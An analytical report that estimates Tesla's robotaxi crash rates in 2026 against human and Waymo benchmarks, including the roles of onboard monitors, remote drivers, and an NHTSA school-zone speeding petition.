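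At a rate of 4.4 per million miles, human drivers would have about 3.5 minor collisions in 800,000 miles. If no more than three of the 14 robotaxi crashes were hard enough to count by Tesla's definition, the robotaxis did no worse than this benchmark. That is quite possible, since Tesla first reported airbag deployments in two of the crashes but now says there were none, and most of the other crashes were scrapes or bumps. Tesla has the restraint-system data and could report exactly how many crashes qualify.

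Other flaws in the benchmark favour the robotaxis. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that Tesla counts its own major collisions mainly by airbag deployments, while the national figure also includes vehicles that needed a tow but whose airbags didn't deploy. This inflates the human rate. The average American car is also more than 12 years old, whereas the robotaxis are 2026 models. People driving Teslas with active safety features go about 2.3 million miles between major collisions, more than three times as far as the national average, so a robotaxi could crash less often than the average driver but more often than a person driving the same car.

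A better test, which the Insurance Institute used for Waymo, is to count only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives an example of what this excludes: a car scraping its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot, which a company had to log as a crash under the older rules. Two of the 14 Tesla crashes seem clear enough to count. One sent the monitor for a medical evaluation, and in the other a remote operator drove into a fence and someone had a minor injury. Four more are arguable, those involving the city bus, the reversing car, the tow truck and the trailer hitch.

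That makes two to six crashes, or 2.5 to 7.5 per million miles, compared with the Institute's human rate of 3.5 for Austin. Even the high estimate of six crashes has an interval of 2.8 to 16 per million miles, which includes the human rate.

| Assumption | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrek's February estimate | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 4 times as high |
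| Lower mileage | 14 | 600,000 | 23.3 | 5.3 times as high |
| One unpaid mile for each paid mile | 14 | 1,600,000 | 8.8 | Twice as high |
| Only crashes with passengers, and only paid miles | 5–7 | 800,000 | 6.3–8.8 | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Only crashes a person would, or might, report to the police | 2–6 | 800,000 | 2.5–7.5 | From 28% lower to about twice as high |

The first four rows use Tesla's benchmark of 4.4, and the last uses the Insurance Institute's 3.5. Only the last row compares similar crashes for robotaxis and human drivers, and its estimate is too uncertain to show which were safer. The claim that the robotaxis were "four times worse" is therefore unproven, as is any claim that they matched human drivers.

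### A comparison with Waymo's test cars

A comparison with another supervised fleet avoids the problem of unreported human crashes. Waymo's 2019 test cars in Phoenix also had a person on board, and Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however slight. They list 18 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, excluding two they classed as simulated, for a rate of about 3.0 per million miles (interval 1.7 to 4.7). Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles are more than five times as many per mile, even though the federal order lets a company leave out some minor contacts. If Tesla's cars actually drove 1.6 million miles, their rate was still more than twice Waymo's, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

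The types of crash also differ. Waymo's test cars never hit a fixed object, while Tesla's cars, with the software driving, hit a chain and a pole and touched two curbs over a much shorter distance.

Waymo drove on suburban roads around Phoenix, which may have had fewer tight spaces than Austin's streets and alleys. Its safety drivers also sat at the wheel and could steer. These differences may explain part of the gap. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that Tesla's supervised service was having more minor contacts than Waymo's had six years earlier.

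### How the monitors affect the count

Electrek considered Tesla's crash rate especially damning because every car had a monitor whose job was to prevent crashes. The monitors' presence does count against the software, because the 14 crashes reflect only the software errors that the monitors did not stop. Unless the monitors caused crashes themselves, the software alone would have had at least as many.

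How many more crashes the software would have had without monitors depends on *c*, the share of its errors that people caught in time. In seven of the 14 crashes, the software was driving when the car touched an object or a dog, a rate of 8.8 per million miles based on Electrek's mileage figure. The crash reports are consistent with monitors catching half of such errors or nine in ten. At half, the software alone would have had 17.5 of these contacts per million miles, and at nine in ten, it would have had 88.

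A monitor in the passenger seat might easily miss the kinds of contact that did happen. Two happened while the car was reversing, and the scrape against the tow truck was on the left, the far side from the monitor. A monitor could more easily see a stopped truck or a pedestrian straight ahead and press the switch. The monitors may therefore have prevented crashes more serious than those in the federal data, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

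No published account describes a monitor stopping the car to avoid a collision. The monitors' only recorded actions before a crash are the two requests for remote help. These accounts are a poor guide to how often monitors intervened, because a successful stop rarely leads to a crash report.

Tesla does not publish how many times its monitors have intervened. Techdirt reported that, within days of the launch, NHTSA was asking Tesla about robotaxis breaking traffic laws in Austin. Those questions are a sign that the software made mistakes missing from the crash data, but they do not show how often the software made them or how many would have led to a crash without a monitor.

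Tesla has argued that human supervision affects crash rates. Its European safety file covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the Level 2 driver-assistance system it sells to car owners. In the file, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take control among the reasons for the system's low collision rates, and calls judging the system on its manoeuvres alone "a fundamental mischaracterization". By the same reasoning, the Austin crash rate reflects both the software and the monitors.

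Tesla could work out the separate contributions of the software and the monitors from its own records. It would need to count each time a monitor stopped a car or asked for help, and the miles driven in Austin with a monitor on board, including those without passengers. It could then simulate what would have happened without each stop, as Waymo did for its takeovers in Phoenix.

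## Tesla's robotaxis without monitors, and crashes under remote driving

Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor in Austin on January 22, 2026. A passenger posted a video from inside the car, and Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, confirmed the rides had begun, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides*. Many other cars kept their monitors for months. Without a monitor, nobody on board could press a stop button, so any help had to come from Tesla's remote staff, who can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

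### From 380,000 miles to ten million

In late July, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors across six cities. On September 3, it announced one million. In *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, Dow (2026) called this a sharp increase in six weeks. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, put the total at nearly two million through September. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covered about 3.1 million miles through October 18. On December 2, the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles.

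| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Average per week since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 | – |
| September 3 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| September 30 | Nearly 2 million | 250,000 |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 430,000 |
| December 2 | 10 million | 1.07 million |

The totals up to October are consistent. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's best week up to then had 558,000 driverless miles, 438,000 of them in Austin.

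The December total is harder to reconcile with the others. If all ten million miles were driverless, the fleet must have averaged nearly twice the mileage of its best October week for more than six weeks. Its weekly mileage would have had to grow about 18% a week. That is possible, because Tesla's driverless mileage in Austin had just risen 30% in one week.

Tesla used the word "autonomous" in December but "unsupervised" in its earlier claims. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving or tests before paid rides began. Tesla has many supervised miles it could have included. BASENOR puts Tesla's paid robotaxi miles at 2.4 million by the middle of 2026, and at most 16% of those could have been unsupervised.

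If only half of the ten million miles were driverless, dividing the driverless crashes by all ten million would make the driverless crash rate look half as high as it was.

### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla said its first 380,000 unsupervised miles had no "notable" incidents. Elluswamy said any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

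The federal data support Elluswamy's claim for part of that period. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found two reported crashes between mid-June and mid-July. In both, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla with no passengers, and nobody was hurt.

Two crashes in May do not fit his description, because neither involved someone else hitting a stationary car. In Dallas, a Tesla going 5 mph hit a chain across a parking lot entrance, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. In Houston, a Tesla hit a tree stump while a remote operator was driving it. Both crashes were minor, so Tesla could reasonably leave them out of a list of notable incidents. A Tesla in Austin had hit a similar chain the previous September with a monitor in the car, so neither the monitor nor the next eight months of development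 prevented this kind of crash.

Even if nobody was hurt, 380,000 miles is too short a distance to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, zero injury crashes over that distance would put the true rate below about 7.9 per million miles at 95% confidence. The human benchmark Waymo uses for Austin is 3.25 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance and would have none 29% of the time.

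Tesla needed about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to bring the upper bound down to 3.25. It passed that distance around early September, but the federal data may have included an injury by the end of that month.

### Tesla's first safety report

Tesla published its safety report on October 22. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written brief from a Chinese technology news site, gives its main figures. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles). It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

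Taken at face value, this is much stronger evidence than the July claim. If the expected number is nine, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 8,000. For the airbag crashes, it is about 2%.

The federal data may contradict the claim of no injuries. Motorhead counts one driverless crash in August or September that caused an injury needing hospital treatment. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes a 5 mph crash in Austin involving a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, that led to a minor injury and a hospital visit, but does not say whether anyone was supervising the car.

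That crash may fall outside Tesla's report because a test driver was on board. Of the eight Cybercab crashes in the federal data, four involved driverless cars and four supervised ones. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both crashes with reported injuries to higher-speed tests with a driver. That would explain the difference, but it is hard to reconcile with a hospital visit after a crash at 5 mph, or with Motorhead's count.

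Tesla could also be using a narrower definition of injury. The federal order covers alleged injuries, while a company could count only those confirmed by police or above some level of severity. DoNews gives no definition. The report may also have come out too early to include every injury. It appeared only four days after the period it covers, and injuries can come to light later, as one did after a monitored crash.

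One injury crash would not reverse the result if nine is the right number for human drivers, because it would still mean 89% fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 38% to nearly 100%.

The choice of human benchmark could change the conclusion more. The benchmark of nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, a little below Waymo's Austin figure. Waymo raises its figure to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, it would be about 2.2 per million, and human drivers would have had about seven injury crashes over Tesla's mileage. At the Insurance Institute's lower rate of 1.49 per million for the cities in its Waymo study, they would have had 4.6. The chance of one or no injury crashes would then be about 6%, so counting a single disputed injury would leave the result just short of the usual 5% standard.

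Tesla would also have to match the human benchmark to the places where its cars drove. DoNews lists seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, although Motorhead notes that Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California. The total of 3.1 million miles is about what the driverless fleet alone should have driven by mid-October, so it probably includes few if any supervised miles from California. Tesla could remove the doubt by publishing miles and expected crashes for each city, as Waymo does.

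Empty cars make the injury comparison more favourable to Tesla, as they did for Waymo in the Insurance Institute's study. Removing the monitors strengthened this effect. One of the two injury crashes during the monitored period hurt the monitor, and the same impact might have injured nobody if the car had been empty.

Austin could soon offer a more direct comparison between Tesla and Waymo. In October, Elon Musk declared that the race there "was never a real contest" after Tesla's 438,000 miles in a week passed Waymo's average of 406,000. Lambert points out that Waymo's average covered April through June, and that nationally Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla. Both companies are now collecting evidence in Austin at a similar pace, though the mileage itself doesn't show which cars are safer.

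Waymo's cars have had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin. Tesla would need about 5.8 million miles without an injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than that. If most of the ten million miles were driverless, Tesla may already have driven far enough, and whether it can show this depends on how many injury crashes its cars had in those miles.

### Crash rates before and after the monitors left

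Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The 24 crashes without a monitor happened over nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million miles, with an interval of 7.7 to 18.

Fortune (2026) repeated the commonly reported estimate for the monitored cars, 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. By that estimate, the crash rate fell by about 30% after the monitors left, although chance could explain the difference. Using the 17 crashes through March 2026 and the larger mileage estimates for that period, the monitored rate was 10 or 11 per million miles, almost the same as the rate without monitors.

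The estimates for the monitored period are based on paid miles, while the driverless totals appear to include every mile driven without a monitor. If including unpaid miles halves the monitored rate to 8.8 per million, as in the earlier calculation, the rate rose after the monitors left.

Motorhead says driverless crashes "surged" from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla's mileage grew faster than its crash count.

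| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Driverless miles (millions, approximate) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 31 | 9 | 0.4–0.5 | 18–23 |
| August | 9 | 0.5–0.6 | 15–18 |
| September | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 24 | 2 | 12 |

The crash rate in September was about a third of the rate up to the end of August. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall, but some September crashes may not have reached the federal data yet. One apparent improvement during the monitored period had already disappeared once late reports came in. Motorhead's conclusion that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles does not hold for the driverless cars in 2026, at least on the figures available in November.

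A great deal besides the monitors changed, so we can't conclude that they had prevented hardly any crashes.

Tesla kept developing the software, so improvements could have offset the loss of the monitors. Suppose the software used to make 30 errors per million miles that would have ended in a crash, and monitors caught 60% of them, leaving 12 crashes. If Tesla then reduced the errors to 12 per million miles and removed the monitors, the crash rate would be the same, even though the monitors had been preventing 18 crashes per million miles.

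The service also opened in Houston and Dallas in April, in small areas and with few cars. According to Electrek, one tracking project found three active cars in Houston, seven in Dallas and about 16 in Austin in June. Electrek also reported that Tesla was not yet running cars without monitors on higher-speed routes. If Tesla removed monitors first where its software performed best, the driverless cars had easier driving than the monitored ones.

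The cars and their hours also changed. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the first Cybercabs without a steering wheel or pedals entered commercial service in Austin on September 3. Loynds reports that Tesla at first ended Cybercab service in Austin at 11 p.m., then began offering rides around the clock.

Most importantly for measuring masking, Tesla may have moved part of the monitors' job to its remote staff. Monitors used to call for help when they noticed that the car was stuck. Now someone elsewhere, or the software, has to notice. If Tesla added remote staff or had them watch the cars more closely, the comparison is between two kinds of human help and does not show how the software would do alone. Tesla has not published how many remote staff it had in either period.

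NHTSA's threshold for reporting minor crashes was the same in both periods, because the new, higher threshold took effect just before Tesla's service began.

Tesla ran cars with and without monitors at the same time during 2026, so it may already have the data for a fairer test. That test would have to compare cars running the same software on the same streets in the same weeks, ideally with monitors assigned at random. At 12 crashes per million miles, a test with a million miles in each group would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a tripling of the crash rate. Simulating what would have happened if each monitor had not stopped the car, as suggested earlier, would need far fewer miles.

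### Five crashes with a remote driver in control

A teleoperator was driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, according to Motorhead, which blames Tesla for all five. Electrek describes the first three in detail.

| Crash | Why the car needed help | What happened under remote driving | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The software would not move forward, so the monitor asked for help | The operator accelerated, turned left, went up a curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | Minor injury |
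| January 2026, Austin | The monitor asked for help with navigation | The operator drove into a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | No reported injury |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road | The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Damaged bumper, no injury |

Motorhead counts two later crashes, for a total of five. Tesla says that in four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. It gives no reason for the operator taking control in the fifth.

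All three speeds in the table are below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit keeps the impacts slight, but operators still hit large fixed objects. At 8 mph, a car moves about 3.5 feet during a 300-millisecond network delay, so delay alone is unlikely to explain a collision with a fence. The operator may have had a poor view of the curb or misjudged the turn. In the July and January crashes, a monitor was also in the car but did not prevent the impact.

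The stump was different because grass hid it. Someone sitting in the car might also have missed it, but they could have got out to look before driving off the road.

The crash reports contain only crashes, so they leave out any remote takeover that went well. Every takeover in them therefore ended in a collision, as Electrek and Loynds both observe. Electrek also treats the crash in Houston, where only three cars were active, as a sign of how often the cars need rescuing, but a single crash cannot show whether they needed a remote driver twice that month or two hundred times.

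### How the federal data recorded them

The structured fields in Tesla's reports do not reliably show who was driving. The Houston report was the first to list a remote operator in the field for the type of driver, with the entry "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Earlier reports left the field blank or named an operator inside the car. Motorhead found that two of the five crashes had no remote operator listed in that field, and these must be the July and January crashes. A monitor was on board in both, which may be why Tesla did not list the remote operator who was steering.

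Tesla also marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five reports. The 30-second rule could explain this if the software had been driving shortly before the operator took over. Alternatively, Tesla may consider the system engaged while someone drives the car through it. Tesla described the system in the Houston crash as "being supported remotely" by a "remote assistance operator", which suggests the second explanation. Under the SAE definitions, that operator was driving, even though Tesla calls the job assistance.

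A researcher who relied on the engagement field would therefore blame the software for all five crashes. Selecting crashes by driver type would miss the first two and would not show who was steering in the other three, because the same code covers both remote driving and remote assistance. Only the written descriptions show who was steering, and Tesla withheld those until May 2026. Anyone who used the 14 early crashes to judge Tesla's software unknowingly included one in which a person had driven into a fence.

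The fields can also be wrong about what the car was doing. In June 2026, an SUV reversed into a Model Y in an Austin parking lot, and the Tesla needed a tow. According to Tesla's description, its car had stopped, but the field for the car's movement lists it as backing up, a discrepancy that greatly affects who appears responsible.

Waymo told Senator Markey that it does not use remote driving, so its cars have no comparable crashes. Motorhead searched more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 and found none that described a person driving remotely at the time of a crash. This confirms that the companies work differently, but not that remote driving makes a service more dangerous overall. A Waymo car that remote advice cannot free has to wait for a roadside crew, and a car stuck in traffic is also a hazard.

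### Whether a remote-driving crash counts against the software

Crashes under remote driving belong in Tesla's rate when a passenger or a city is judging the safety of the service. Tesla chose to use remote drivers, and a person hurt when a robotaxi hits a fence is hurt by the service whether software or a remote driver was steering.

These crashes are weaker evidence about how the software drives. The cars would not have hit the fence, the barricade or the stump if they had stopped and stayed still, so in the masking formula these crashes belong in *h*, the rate of crashes that human intervention causes, not in *e*.

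The software still contributed to the crashes under remote driving. Motorhead argues that they show that Tesla's cars need remote drivers where the software fails, although it accepts that this does not disqualify the cars from Level 4. That is a fair reading. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, but it does not have to be able to drive away again. A car that often gets stuck is a worse robotaxi, and each rescue adds a small risk.

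That risk has two parts. Let *r* be the number of times per million miles that a remote driver takes control, and *p* the probability that one of those drives ends in a crash. Then the contribution of remote driving to *h* is

*r* × *p*

Three of the five crashes happened after Tesla began removing monitors. If all three are among the 24 driverless crashes, *r* × *p* is about 1.5 per million miles, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.4. Excluding those three would lower the driverless crash rate from 12 to 10.5 per million miles.

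The crash reports do not give *r* and *p* separately. If remote drivers took control once every 1,000 miles, they drove about 2,000 times in two million miles, and about one drive in 670 ended in a crash. If they took control once every 10,000 miles, they drove about 200 times, and about one drive in 67 ended in a crash. In the first case, Tesla's main problem would be software that gets stuck too often. In the second, it would be the remote driving, which better training, cameras or speed limits might improve.

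Remote driving could also prevent some crashes by moving a stopped car before somebody hits it from behind. The published crash descriptions cannot show how often that happens. Tesla could calculate both effects from a log of every remote drive that recorded the reason, the distance, where the car was standing and how the drive ended. Such a log would matter more as the Cybercab fleet grows, because Cybercabs have no steering wheel, so a police officer or roadside worker cannot get in and drive one out of the way.

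### The school-zone petition

Some errors don't lead to a crash or a call for help. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones while the software is driving. The agency opened a review on October 9, covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

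The petitioner, who asked for an investigation, supplied links to three videos. NHTSA lists four reports in all, with no crashes or injuries, and has not found a defect. It is reviewing the petition to decide whether to grant it.

If the allegation is true, Tesla's crash rate could stay the same for a long time, because a car can speed past a school on many mornings before a child steps into the road. The speeding would still make that moment more dangerous. A car travelling at 30 mph instead of 20 has 2.25 times the kinetic energy and covers about 15 more feet each second before it starts to brake.

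Human helpers are also unlikely to correct this error. A monitor whose main control is a stop button might hesitate to halt a car in traffic for going slightly too fast, and a remote assistant who waits for a request would never get one if the software did not recognise the school zone. The return of monitors might therefore do little to prevent the error.

Three videos cannot show how common the speeding is, but Tesla could measure it from its own records, which should contain each car's speed and position. The company would need to match those records to the hours when each school zone is active, then report the share of passes in which a car exceeded the limit and by how much. Many human drivers also speed past schools, so roadside measurements of their speeds in the same zones would provide a comparison. Tesla could probably produce a reliable figure within a few school weeks, because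 its cars cover hundreds of thousands of driverless miles a week in Austin.
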